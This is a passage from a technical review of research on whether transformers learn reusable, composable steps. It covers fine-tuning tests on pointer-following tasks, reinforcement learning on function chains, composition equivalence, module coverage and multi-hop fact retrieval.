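| | | 20,000 | 0.99 |

When the team trained networks on a whole task and its parts together, they used 100,000 examples of the verbose version and, alongside PERM, 40,000 of Pointer Execution. Both fine-tuned networks reached 0.99 with half as many examples. The difference is larger at lower accuracies. One jointly trained network that had failed to learn PEN at all scored 0.91 on the verbose version with 100,000 examples of it, while the network that already knew PEN scored 0.92 with 8,000.

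These budgets are only a rough guide, because the networks may have needed fewer examples than the team supplied. This is especially likely for Pointer Execution, where 40,000 examples gave a score of 1.00. The jointly trained networks were also learning several other tasks, which could have helped or hindered them.

The team concludes that a small constant number of examples is not enough, since the network needed between 25,000 and 50,000 to reach its best accuracy on the verbose version. But training on the composite task did make the sub-tasks easier to learn, so they suggest that the solution may be partly compositional even though the learning is not. These claims are compatible, because a network could work out a matching step from a million PEN examples and reuse it in another task, yet be unable to reuse a matching step from a sub-task in PEN.

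They also treat the fast learning as some evidence that the network solves PEN by stepping left, matching and stepping right. The result doesn't support this inference, because a network can solve the verbose version without the *left* step. A sharper test would be to fine-tune the network to write the word to the left of a given word.

### What else could make fine-tuning fast

A network trained on PEN has already learned many skills unrelated to following pointers, such as building the words from characters, placing the spaces, and copying a whole word without misspelling it. A fresh network has to learn all of these from the sub-task examples. Even a network that had solved PEN as a single, indivisible routine would therefore have an advantage over a fresh one. It would have a further advantage on the verbose version, whose answers contain every word of the PEN answer.

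Thomm and colleagues state that learning the composite task first significantly improves data efficiency over training from scratch. This is plausible given the joint-training budgets, but they report no from-scratch accuracies at the sizes they used for fine-tuning, so it is unknown how large the total improvement is.

Some sub-tasks need few examples regardless of what the network has already learned. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), the task is to compute a × b + c × d and keep only the last digit. Four digits give 10,000 possible inputs, so 160 examples cover 1.6% of them. The same examples cover 80% of the 100 possible inputs to each smaller task, the multiplication and the addition. Separate models for the smaller tasks could generalise from this data, but a single model could not, even when the researchers gave it the same intermediate answers by training it to write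 out both products and their sum. In a case like this, a network that learned a part quickly would do so mostly because the part has few possible inputs.

Training on almost any structured task can also help with a later one. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), networks without earlier training averaged 11.3% on one algorithmic task. The average was 94.4% for networks that started with attention layers from a model trained on one kind of abstract data and their other layers from a model trained on another kind. Neither of those two models had trained on the task itself.

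*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports on a network that was trained on a copying task named Identity and then fine-tuned on a retrieval task named Haystack. The network scored 18.8% on Haystack when it kept all its weights from Identity, and 99.0% when it kept only its attention weights and the other layers were reinitialised. Training on a different task can therefore help a great deal, although copying and retrieval may well share a primitive, in which case the help would not be purely generic. The result also shows how a decompositionality test can miss a reusable part. The attention layers contained something useful, but the other pretrained layers interfered with it, and fine-tuning the whole network did not fix this. Thomm and colleagues transferred whole networks, so their results could understate what the networks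 had learned.

Fine-tuning can also teach the network the sub-step it is meant to reveal. With 50,000 examples, a network might learn to match words even if it had no matching step before. The smallest fine-tuning sets are therefore the most informative, and the best evidence of reuse in these experiments is the score of 0.80 on Pointer Execution after 1,000 examples. A stricter test would retrain only the network's input and output layers, as Gonon and colleagues did in their match-and-copy experiment.

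### The missing control

Researchers could first train a control network on a different task in the same format. This would help separate the effect of learning the format from the effect of learning the operations. The inputs could be the same lists of five-character words, and the answer could be all the words whose middle digit is even, in their original order. After a million examples, the control network would be able to read the lists, copy words and stop, but its training would not have required it to follow pointers. The researchers would then fine-tune it on the same sets of verbose examples as the PEN network.

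If the control also reached about 0.92 with 8,000 examples, the fast learning would not be evidence of a reusable matching step. If it did no better than a fresh network, the format would explain little of the fast learning. If it landed in between, the gap between the fresh network and the control would measure what comes from the format, from copying and from training in general, and the gap between the control and the PEN network would measure what comes from PEN itself. Without a new million-example run, the researchers could still fine-tune the PEN network on the even-digit task and see whether it gains as much over a fresh network there as it does on the verbose version.

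A weaker control is to scramble the earlier training data. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested whether training on five abstract tasks helps a model predict a chemical property, lipophilicity. The researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, which kept the vocabulary, lengths and token frequencies but destroyed the order. Every model trained on shuffled data lost the benefit and did no better than a model that started from random weights, so exposure to the tokens alone was not enough in that case. For PEN, though, shuffling would destroy both the format and the pointers, so this control could not separate their effects.

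### Testing single functions after training on chains

Researchers can avoid fine-tuning on the sub-task if they write it in the same notation as the composite task. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a pre-trained language model with 8 billion weights, and 24 functions that transform strings of letters. Each problem consists of a short piece of code, such as f3(f2(f1(x))), and an input string. A problem that tests a single function has the same form, with one call instead of three.

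The prompts never define the functions, which removes much of the confound from earlier training. A model may already be able to reverse a string, but it can learn which function, if any, does this only from the training problems.

The main experiment trained the model only on chains of three functions. The model first learned to reproduce worked solutions with correct answers, through supervised fine-tuning. It then went through reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each problem and no labels for the individual steps. Each attempt earned a reward only if its final string was right.

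Adding reinforcement learning on chains after supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points, to about the level of models trained directly on single functions. The gain averaged 40.3 points on new chains of different lengths, but was much smaller on chains that the model had seen in training. These results are consistent with supervised fine-tuning teaching the model to apply the functions mainly within familiar chains, and reinforcement learning helping it apply them elsewhere.

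These models work step by step, however, and their worked solutions contained reasoning as well as the final answer. Kong and colleagues therefore set an easier version of the problem than the one a PEN network faces, since a PEN network has to find intermediate results that its training answers don't show. Supervised fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on single functions, given how much practice it offered in applying them. The second stage also gave the model extra practice, so the 43.7 points include the effects of both reinforcement learning and additional training.

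Kong and colleagues explain the gain with a simple piece of probability. Suppose a useful step, such as applying a function correctly after an unfamiliar neighbour, occurs in a share p of the model's attempts. Let a be the success rate of attempts with the step, b the success rate of attempts without it, and r the success rate overall. Among successful attempts, the share with the step is higher than p by

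p(1 − p)(a − b) / r.

For example, if the step occurs in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it, then the overall success rate r is 23% and the step occurs in about 22% of successful attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the step becomes more common. Training on worked solutions that never include the step can't do this. But if the model never makes the step, its frequency p is zero and reinforcement learning can't strengthen it. The calculation shows how rewarding whole answers can improve individual steps, but not that this happened inside the model.

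### Practising parts and practising wholes

Kong and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning on single functions with reinforcement learning on three-function chains. Both runs lasted 300 steps and started from the same model, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning on three-function chains. The researchers then tested both resulting models on new four-function chains.

| Training | Accuracy on new four-function chains |
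|---|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on three-function chains | 42.6% |

Training on single functions raised the model's score by 10 points, compared with 37.8 points for training on whole tasks. After training on single functions, the model still failed about 85% of the time, so knowing the functions was not enough.

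To find out what was missing, the researchers removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement-learning data, along with every chain that contained them. Supervised fine-tuning had still covered these functions, but the model did worse on problems that used them. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers put the eight functions back as single-function problems, but the gain did not extend well to longer chains. It recovered much more when they put the functions back inside chains.

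The same held for routing, the researchers' term for the rules about which earlier results go into the next function. One rule passes on only the first step's result, while another joins the results of the first two steps. Removing a routing rule harmed performance on new chains. Short chains that used the rule largely restored that performance, and they did so better than longer chains. A model can therefore know every function and still lack a reusable way to connect them.

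The supervised stage also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers left four functions out of supervised fine-tuning but included all 24 in reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell only from 0.98 to 0.96 on familiar three-function chains, but from 0.55 to 0.36 on new ones. Supervised fine-tuning on chains of two and three functions also gave better results than fine-tuning on single functions, even on tests of single functions. Reinforcement learning helped most when its chains did not overlap with those of the supervised stage.

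### The asymmetry between composing and decomposing

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tests the same contrast on data structures, such as lists and trees. A single-operation problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which produces [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composite problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which produces [2, 5, 4, 3]. An error in any operation can make the results of all later operations wrong.

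The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, the same number of reinforcement-learning steps on either single operations or sequences. The reward depended only on the final answer. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths of up to 30, at three levels of dependency:

- In a chain of one operation, such as repeated insertion, the model must stay accurate for many steps. Training on single insertions helped only slightly with chains, while training on chains improved both.
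- In a chain of mixed operations, the model must also switch between insertion and deletion. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on these chains, however many switches they contained. Training on chains clearly improved them, and did about as well as single-operation training on the single operations. Two other language models showed the same pattern.
- In a branching task, the model must work on separate parts and then combine the results. The example was a segment tree, which splits a list into halves until each piece has one number, then merges summaries of the pieces. The model trained on single operations fell to near zero as the lists grew. The model trained on whole trees did much better but also declined sharply.

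The researchers found the same asymmetry in a test of tool use, where the model must translate a request into commands for other software. Training on requests that needed one command did not carry over well to requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several worked for both. This evidence is preliminary because the test used only 300 training examples of each kind and 300 test examples.

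Part of the asymmetry could come from unequal practice. The researchers matched the number of training steps, but the model practises insertion ten times in a chain of ten insertions and only once in a single-operation problem. Kong and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, since each of their chains uses three functions. Their longer runs make this less worrying, because restoring the removed functions as single-function problems still worked less well than restoring them inside chains after 1,000 steps instead of 300.

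### Error compounding and coverage

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* also gives a mathematical account of why parts carry over poorly to wholes. Let ε be a model's error rate on single operations, drawn from the distribution it trained on. Under the paper's assumptions, its chance of failing a composite task is at most

C × ε,

where C measures how poorly the single-operation data covers the situations that arise in the composite task. A situation here is the set of operations the model could do next, each with its input. To find C, divide the expected number of times a correct run meets each situation by that situation's share of the single-operation data, and take the largest result.

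For a task with T operations, C is at least T. It equals T only if situations appear in the single-operation data in the same proportions as in the composite task. Even with this perfect coverage, errors compound, so a model with a 1% error rate on single operations could fail up to 20% of chains with 20 operations.

Poor coverage weakens the guarantee. If a situation arises once in every chain but makes up only one in 1,000 of the single-operation examples, C is at least 1,000. The model could then have an error rate of 0.1% on single operations, all of it in that situation, and fail every chain. Switching between operations tends to create such situations, because one operation receives inputs that another has produced. Branching adds situations that single-operation data can't contain, in which several different operations are ready and the model must choose one, so even perfect accuracy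 on single operations doesn't guarantee any accuracy on the whole task.

Errors do not accumulate when a model is trained on whole chains and tested on single operations. If a mistake in the first operation always makes the final answer wrong, a model that solves 90% of chains must get the first operation right at least 90% of the time. Its accuracy on separate single-operation problems should also be at least 90% if those problems resemble the first steps of chains.

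This last inference assumes that the model is equally likely to err on an operation whether the operation stands alone or begins a chain. This would be true of a model that reuses its operations, but not of one whose operations are tied to familiar chains. The proof therefore explains why decomposing should be easier than composing for a model with reusable operations, but it can't establish that a given model has them. The poor results of supervised fine-tuning on single functions in Kong and colleagues' experiment show that the assumption can fail.

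Kong and colleagues proved a related result. In their model of reasoning, known parts will combine correctly in a new problem if training has included every local connection the problem needs. In both accounts, generalisation depends on *module coverage*, the extent to which training includes each primitive in the positions and pairings used in the test. Composite problems provide these pairings automatically, unlike isolated sub-tasks.

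### When the model already knows the parts

A decompositionality test must be interpreted differently if the network could already do the sub-tasks before it was trained on the composite task. Thomm and colleagues' networks started from random weights, so they must have learned any pointer-following step from training on PEN or PERM. Llama could already manipulate strings, but it had to learn what each named function does. Qwen could already do many of the data-structure operations, and in the branching task it was close to perfect on them before any further training. Its high accuracy on the sub-tasks afterwards shows only that composite training did not damage these abilities. Researchers therefore need to test pre-trained models on the sub-tasks both before and after composite training.

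How much a model improves from training on a whole task also depends on whether it has learned the parts. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about invented people. Some questions required recalling facts from training, some required using facts in the prompt, and composite questions required both.

A model trained with supervision on about 181,000 composite questions was 90% accurate on sequences of relations it had seen in training, such as "business partner" followed by "occupation". Its accuracy was 76% on new sequences of familiar relations, but 18% when a sequence included a relation absent from the training questions. A model trained only on the two separate skills scored 35%, 28% and 24% on the same tests. Composite training was therefore far better for recombining familiar relations, in line with Kong and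 colleagues' results, but worse for unfamiliar ones.

Reinforcement learning on composite questions then greatly improved the model that had started with the separate skills, but barely improved the models that had started with composite questions. On questions with unfamiliar relations, the model that had learned the skills first performed better however the researchers divided the composite data between the two stages. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well on all three tests.

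## Testing on combinations left out of training

To test a network on a held-out composition, researchers might train it on function 3 followed by function 8, and function 8 followed by function 5, then test it on function 5 followed by function 3. They use fresh inputs for both the practised and new sequences, so they can recognise a network that has learned a separate rule for each practised sequence.

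A network can answer a held-out sequence correctly without combining anything if that sequence computes the same function as one from training. It can also fail because training never showed a function in the position where the test uses it, even if the network reuses its parts in familiar positions.

### Larger problems and familiar sub-steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents each problem as a *computation graph*, in which each node is a value and the arrows show which earlier values it was computed from. In long multiplication, the digits of the two numbers are the first nodes, the single-digit products and carries come later, and the answer is the last node. The other tasks were logic puzzles and the problem that Thomm and colleagues call Highest Subsequence Sum.

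"Faith and Fate" fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on each task, using about 1.8 million problems for multiplication. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on problems with wider or deeper computation graphs. Training it to write out the steps produced the same pattern.

To explain the successes, the researchers counted how often each value in the model's working had appeared in training together with all the steps that led to it. These pieces of working were much more common in training when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that the models were largely matching familiar pieces of working instead of following a general procedure. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size they had not practised, 82.3% of the correct answers also followed written steps with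 at least one error.

Familiarity correlates with success, but common pieces of computation may also be easier. The test also changed the size of the problems, so a model that could combine steps in new ways might still fail because it had to carry out more of them. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, point out that studies of pattern matching have mostly not defined it precisely and have diagnosed it only after seeing how a model did. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, include *Faith and Fate* among studies that relied on a few ad hoc ways of dividing the data, which they blame for the field's inconsistent findings.

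### Thousands of sequences from a few dozen

Ramesh and colleagues tested new combinations without making the problems larger. Each input named five functions and gave six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Each function was a random *bijection*, a one-to-one table of symbol replacements. As described earlier, each position had its own functions and the option of leaving the symbols unchanged, which gave 3,125 possible sequences.

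Step-by-step models trained on only 30 to 100 of these sequences handled the full set almost perfectly. Models trained only on the 21 single functions (counting "do nothing" as one) could not combine them, but could once ten longer sequences were added to the training data. LSTMs, an older network design without attention, failed in the same experiment.

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) reports a similar result for a transformer that computes parity by writing out its steps. Each task was to compute the parity of a different set of seven bits out of 15, and training on 122 sets was enough for the transformer to compute parity for about 6,400 others. Each set gives a different function, so the transformer could not have solved the new tasks by reusing a whole function from training.

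Direct models did far worse on the bijections, failing to generalise even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 sequences. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a direct model would have to learn extra copies of its functions to apply them in different orders, because each layer has its own weights. But that doesn't explain the failure here, since each function always appeared in the same position and one copy of each would have been enough. Ramesh and colleagues also proved that a transformer can in principle solve the task directly, so training must have led to weights that worked only for the sequences seen in training.

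Direct models did succeed on one kind of pair, which combined any of 25 bijections with any of 25 permutations. The permutations rearrange the six symbols without changing them. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, a direct model could handle them all. A bijection depends only on what a symbol is and a permutation only on where it is, so neither function relies on the other's result and the network can work out both at once.

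Step-by-step models that had always seen each function in its own position also failed when functions moved elsewhere, much like the network with one table per position described earlier. Adding 100 sequences with displaced functions to the training data helped only partly, and accuracy fell as more functions were displaced. No training set the researchers tried led to full generalisation across the roughly four million sequences possible when any function can go in any position.

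### When a new sequence is an old function

Pruthi and colleagues argue that two properties of the data explain much of the variation in such results. One is *composition equivalence*, which means that two different sequences of primitives compute the same function. Suppose one primitive sorts the letters of a word and another, called mode, returns the most common letter. Sorting "banana" gives "aaabnn", whose most common letter is "a". Applying mode first gives "a", which sorting leaves unchanged. The two orders give the same result for every word, so the answers a network learns for one order are also correct for the other.

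Equivalence can also be approximate. For "banana", keeping only the vowels and then taking the most common letter gives "a", and so does the reverse order. For "apples", keeping the vowels first gives "a", because "a" and "e" tie and ties go to the earlier letter of the alphabet. Taking the most common letter first gives "p", which is then removed because it isn't a vowel, leaving nothing.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on two sets of six functions. One set consisted of random bijections on the 26 letters, and they checked that no two sequences of these were equivalent. The other consisted of string operations such as sorting, taking the mode and keeping vowels, and many sequences of these were equivalent. A sequence used each function at most once, giving 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six. They trained on 80% of the sequences of a given length, tested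 on the remaining 20%, and counted an answer as correct only if every character was right.

On the bijections, the direct models scored 0% on held-out sequences of every length from two to six. They scored 90% to 100% on new strings with sequences seen in training, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure. The step-by-step models were almost perfect on the held-out sequences.

A direct model can do well on the practised sequences by memorising combinations, because several bijections applied in a row form a single bijection. For sequences of six functions, it would need 576 tables, one for each practised sequence, instead of six. The scores suggest that it learned something closer to a separate table for each sequence.

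Adding a function that does nothing made the direct models almost perfect on held-out sequences of bijections. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to equivalent sequences. A sequence of six bijections and one "do nothing" computes the same function wherever the "do nothing" goes, so each order of the bijections has seven equivalent versions. If some versions are in training and others in the test, a model can recognise the order of the bijections and ignore the extra step. In a separate experiment, direct models had to see at least four or five of the seven versions before they could handle the others.

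The researchers then used sequences of six string operations and varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 0.4% when none had one, 10% when half did, 45% when 70% did and 78% when all did. Gemma 3-1B, a small pre-trained language model, showed the same trend after fine-tuning. Having an equivalent in training was not always enough, since accuracy was well below 50% when half the test sequences had one. Some equivalences held for only some inputs, and some groups of equivalent sequences were too small to learn well.

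### How a loose test inflates the score

These percentages depend on which sequences count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and linked the two if their outputs matched at least 1% of the time. All sequences connected by a chain of links formed one group. To create a test with no sharing, they kept each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. They also repeated the experiment with higher matching thresholds.

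| Matching outputs needed for a link | Accuracy with no groups shared | Accuracy with all groups shared |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Requiring 95% agreement before counting two sequences as related makes the test easier, because sequences that agree on 90% of inputs can then be split between training and the test. A direct model scored 0.84 on this test and 0.04 when the researchers also separated the weakly related sequences. Someone who removed only near-exact duplicates could conclude that direct models are good at composition.

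A 1% threshold can put sequences that rarely agree with each other in the same group, because a chain of weak links can connect them. The groups also tended to differ in their last two functions, so keeping them apart may have kept certain endings out of training and made the test harder for another reason. The bijection experiment is cleaner evidence against direct models because it has no equivalences and the researchers divided its sequences at random.

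### Functions in unfamiliar positions

The other property is module coverage. Pruthi and colleagues measure how far it changes between training and test with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. For one position in the sequence, it is

Σ P_test(f) × ln[P_test(f) / P_train(f)],

where the sum runs over the functions f, and P_test(f) and P_train(f) are the shares of test and training sequences with f in that position. The researchers average this over all positions. They also compute a version for pairs of neighbouring functions.

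Suppose the first function is always A or B. Each comes first in half of the test sequences, but A comes first in only 10% of the training sequences. The divergence for the first position is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If A never came first in training, the divergence would be infinite.

Accuracy fell steadily as the position divergence rose, in both step-by-step and direct models. For the bijections, changes in which functions were neighbours mattered less, and accuracy dropped only when training left out some pairs altogether. Biased sampling also left fewer distinct sequences in training, which could explain part of the decline. In a comparison with models trained on equally few sequences without the bias, the effect shrank on the string operations but remained significant.

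Coverage also explains most of the failures of the step-by-step models. They were almost perfect on held-out sequences of the length used in training, but did well at other lengths only when these were close to it. The researchers filled the shorter sequences with "do nothing" steps, so changing the length also changed where the real functions appeared. Failures at new lengths, which Kong and colleagues also tested for, may therefore be partly due to gaps in coverage.

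Step-by-step models can use shortcuts too. On the string operations, their final answers were right more often than their intermediate results, as Dziri and colleagues also found with multiplication problems. The two accuracies were identical on the bijections, which had no equivalences to exploit. Researchers who want to know whether a step-by-step model follows the steps should therefore check its intermediate results as well as its final answer.

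### Equivalent programs in a coding benchmark

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama3-8B, a pre-trained model with 8 billion weights. They asked it to predict the output of code from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with several solutions to each. Solutions to the same problem compute the same function, even if their code differs. The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. In separate runs, they fine-tuned the model on four of the six solutions to none, five or all nine of these problems, keeping the total amount of training data the same.

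Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to the tested problems, and only minimally when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this result, so the model was not just linking names to answers. For most of the nine problems, performance improved only when training included other solutions to the same problem.

This shows that equivalent programs can raise a benchmark score, but it is weaker evidence about composition than the bijection experiment. Practice on a function would help almost any learner predict its outputs, whether or not it reuses steps. The solutions also used different libraries and methods, so the researchers could not control which operations appeared in training or their order. They do not claim that equivalence alone caused the gains.

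### A second look at the earlier failures

The direct models of Ramesh and colleagues did poorly on bijections but still scored well above zero. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that this is because Ramesh and colleagues averaged accuracy over practised and new sequences together, and because the "do nothing" steps introduced equivalences.

Averaging could account for much of the difference. Ramesh and colleagues gave credit for each correct symbol. A model that had memorised 2,000 of the 3,125 sequences (64%) and guessed on the rest would get every symbol right in the memorised sequences and a tenth of the symbols right in the others, for a score of about 68%.

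The "do nothing" steps are a less likely cause. Each position in that experiment had its own functions, so moving a "do nothing" step would put a function in a position where it wasn't allowed. In another experiment, every position had the same four functions, and the 3,125 sequences produced only 1,365 distinct functions, but that experiment used step-by-step models.

The direct model learned all 625 pairs of a bijection and a permutation from 250 of them, even though each pair computes a different function. This is also an exception to Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct models fail whenever the function from input to output is new. A more accurate conclusion is that direct models fail on new functions when one step depends on the result of another, at least for random tables and training sets of this size.

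### Operator pairs and a missing rule

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports more success with new combinations. The task uses seven operators on whole numbers from 0 to 63, written as six binary digits. They include OR, which gives a 1 where either number has a 1, and XOR, which gives a 1 where exactly one of them does. A small transformer receives four numbers, a, b, c and d. One operator combines a and b, and a second combines that result with c to give d. The transformer must identify the two operators and apply them to a new number, writing out the steps.

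Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained a transformer on 48 pairs and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every pair. Each operator still appeared in both positions with many partners during training, so module coverage was very good. On four pairs that Gray studied closely, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, and on two others it was about 12%. Simple methods that compared the input numbers with the training examples scored between 0% and 18%. When the transformer had to name the operators without writing the intermediate results, accuracy on the four pairs fell to between 6% and 33%.

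The missing pair is a new function, but it is often similar to one the transformer has seen. XOR followed by OR differs from OR followed by OR only at digits where a and b both have a 1 and c has a 0. On random numbers that is one digit in eight, so the two pairs give the same six-digit result about 45% of the time. Pruthi and colleagues would count them as equivalent at their 1% threshold. The overlap probably helps less here, though, because the transformer also has to name the operators, and "OR, OR" would be wrong. The results are therefore good evidence of some recombination, but it was unreliable and depended heavily on written steps.

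Gray's other experiment withholds part of a single function. At each step, every cell in a row of 0s and 1s takes the parity of itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray left the result for one of them out of the training loss wherever it occurred. A method that guesses from the most similar patterns must get the hidden result wrong, because changing any one cell reverses the parity. For example, 111 gives 1, while 110, 101 and 011 all give 0.

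The transformer predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong guess about the hidden pattern therefore caused later errors in cells that did count towards the penalty. With long training, 47 of 60 runs recovered the missing result. In a test with a related rule, none of the ten runs that predicted only one step succeeded.

Gray presents this as a reply to Dziri and colleagues, since the training data has no piece of graph containing the hidden pattern for the transformer to match. The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. But *Faith and Fate* mainly describes what particular language models learned from ordinary training, while Gray's experiment shows what a transformer can learn under favourable conditions. The training data also contained enough indirect evidence to determine the answer, as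 Gray confirmed with an equation solver that needed only two steps of the row. The experiment does not test combining functions, because the missing result is one entry in a function.

### What larger networks and more varied data can do

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that ordinary networks can handle new combinations in a single pass if they are large enough and train on enough tasks. They worked mostly with multilayer perceptrons. They built each task from a few modules chosen from a larger set, where each module was a grid of weights. They multiplied each chosen grid by a number from 0.5 to 1 and added the results to get a small neural network. The network being trained had to reproduce the small network's outputs, given an input and a description of the task.

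The researchers scored the held-out tasks by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average output. With 16 modules and up to three per task, large networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00, whether the task description listed the modules, named them in words or gave examples of the task. Larger networks generalised better, even though they had more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and the researchers report an even more favourable trend for transformers.

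Every held-out task was designed to be a different function from every training task, so exact equivalence between the two can't explain the scores. The choice of training tasks still mattered, because they had to include every module and could not divide the modules into groups that never appeared together.

The main difference from the bijection experiments is that these tasks add their modules together, so the order doesn't matter and no module has to work on another's result. Close answers also raise R², while Pruthi and colleagues required every character to be right. The results show that a network without special machinery can learn combinations in one pass, but not that it can learn chains.

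The benefit of scale also depends on what the extra data contains. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separately varied the amount of image data, the variety of concepts and the share of combinations, and found that variety drove generalisation more than quantity did. This is compatible with the results of Redhardt and colleagues, who increased the number of different tasks as well as the number of examples.

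### New inputs to a fixed chain

Chang and colleagues tested a true chain but used the same two functions throughout. The first function takes two symbols, x₁ and x₂, and produces an intermediate result b. The second takes b and a third symbol, x₃, and produces the answer. Both functions are random tables, so a network can't guess missing entries from arithmetic patterns. The held-out examples are combinations of three symbols that don't appear in training, although training uses every table entry needed to solve them.

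Suppose two pairs of values for x₁ and x₂ give the same answer with every x₃ that training shows for both. A learner can then treat the pairs as interchangeable. If training shows the first pair with an x₃ that it never shows with the second, the learner can give the same answer for the second. The researchers define the *coverage* of a training set as everything a learner can work out from it by such substitutions.

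They trained GPT-2 models, an early transformer design, from random weights with 50 symbols. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the level of random guessing. Inside it, the models learned an example sooner and more reliably when more values of x₃ showed that the relevant pairs were interchangeable. A training set of 5,000 examples provided at least one such value for every test example, but the models needed about 20,000 examples, a third of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, to generalise fully.

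Chang and colleagues proved that for a learner of this kind, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where n is the number of symbols and k is how many shared values of x₃ the learner requires. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by nearly five. Increasing the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights did not change the exponent. Writing out the intermediate results reduced the data needed, lowering the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 for chains with three functions.

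The models had much more trouble when x₂ also went directly into the second function. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂, so the data provides much less evidence that the pairs share an intermediate result. Models failed to generalise fully even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations. One reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it still represented the intermediate result differently for each x₂. Writing out the steps helped but did not solve the problem.

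These experiments seem to conflict with the 0% scores of Pruthi and colleagues, because here direct models did learn to handle new combinations in a chain. Pruthi and colleagues point out that Chang and colleagues test new inputs to one function, while their own test requires new functions. But the name of a function is also an input to the network, and the same reasoning by substitution works for pairs of bijections. Suppose training includes D then C, A then C, and A then B, but not D then B. A learner can find what D then B does to the letter q as follows:

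1. Find the letter that D then C produces from q.
2. Find the letter r from which A then C produces that same letter. Because C is one-to-one, A must turn r into the same letter that D turns q into.
3. Find what A then B produces from r. This is also what D then B produces from q.

With 24 of the 30 pairs in training, a learner could work out most or all of the held-out pairs in this way, yet the direct models scored zero on sequences of two functions. One possible reason is that the training data gave little evidence for each substitution. With six functions and no repeats, at most three choices of C can show that D and A produce the same letter. The models also trained for only 100 to 200 passes through the data, while Chang and colleagues trained some of theirs for 50,000 and found that performance on examples with little evidence improved late. Training direct models on many more bijections,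 for much longer, would show whether they scored zero because of a lasting inability to reuse steps or because they had too little evidence and training.

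## Chaining several retrievals in one forward pass

A direct model has to complete a chain of retrievals in one forward pass, which is a single run of the input through its layers. Each retrieval depends on the previous one, so the first has to happen in earlier layers than the second. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the network needs the same lookup at more than one depth to chain lookups in any order.

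In the pointer-following tasks PEN and PERM, the input contained every pair the network had to follow. Most experiments below instead use facts that the network learned in training and has to recall from its weights. To do the same lookup at two depths, the network then has to store the facts twice.

### The teacher of the instructor of Jennifer

Suppose a network has learned that Jennifer's instructor is Robert and that Robert's teacher is Emma. A direct model could answer the question "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in three steps:

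1. At the last position of the prompt, attention gathers information from "Jennifer", "instructor" and "teacher".
2. An early layer, whose weights hold the fact about Jennifer, uses "Jennifer" and "instructor" to produce a vector that represents Robert, the bridge entity.
3. A later layer, whose weights hold the fact about Robert, uses that vector and "teacher" to produce Emma.

Suppose only the early layers hold the fact about Robert's teacher. The network can still answer "Who is the teacher of Robert?", because Robert is in the input and the early layers can retrieve the fact. It can't answer the longer question, because the vector for Robert appears only after those layers have run, and activations never travel back to earlier layers. A step-by-step model avoids this by writing "Robert", which sends the name through all the layers again.

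### How much data longer chains need

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style networks on chains of two, three and four hops. They invented 500 people, arranged in five levels of 100, and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". Each relation linked a person to a random person one level up. The training text stated every individual fact and included a sample of questions about people in the bottom level. The researchers then tested the networks on questions left out of the training text. Because the links were random, a network could not guess the answers from a pattern.

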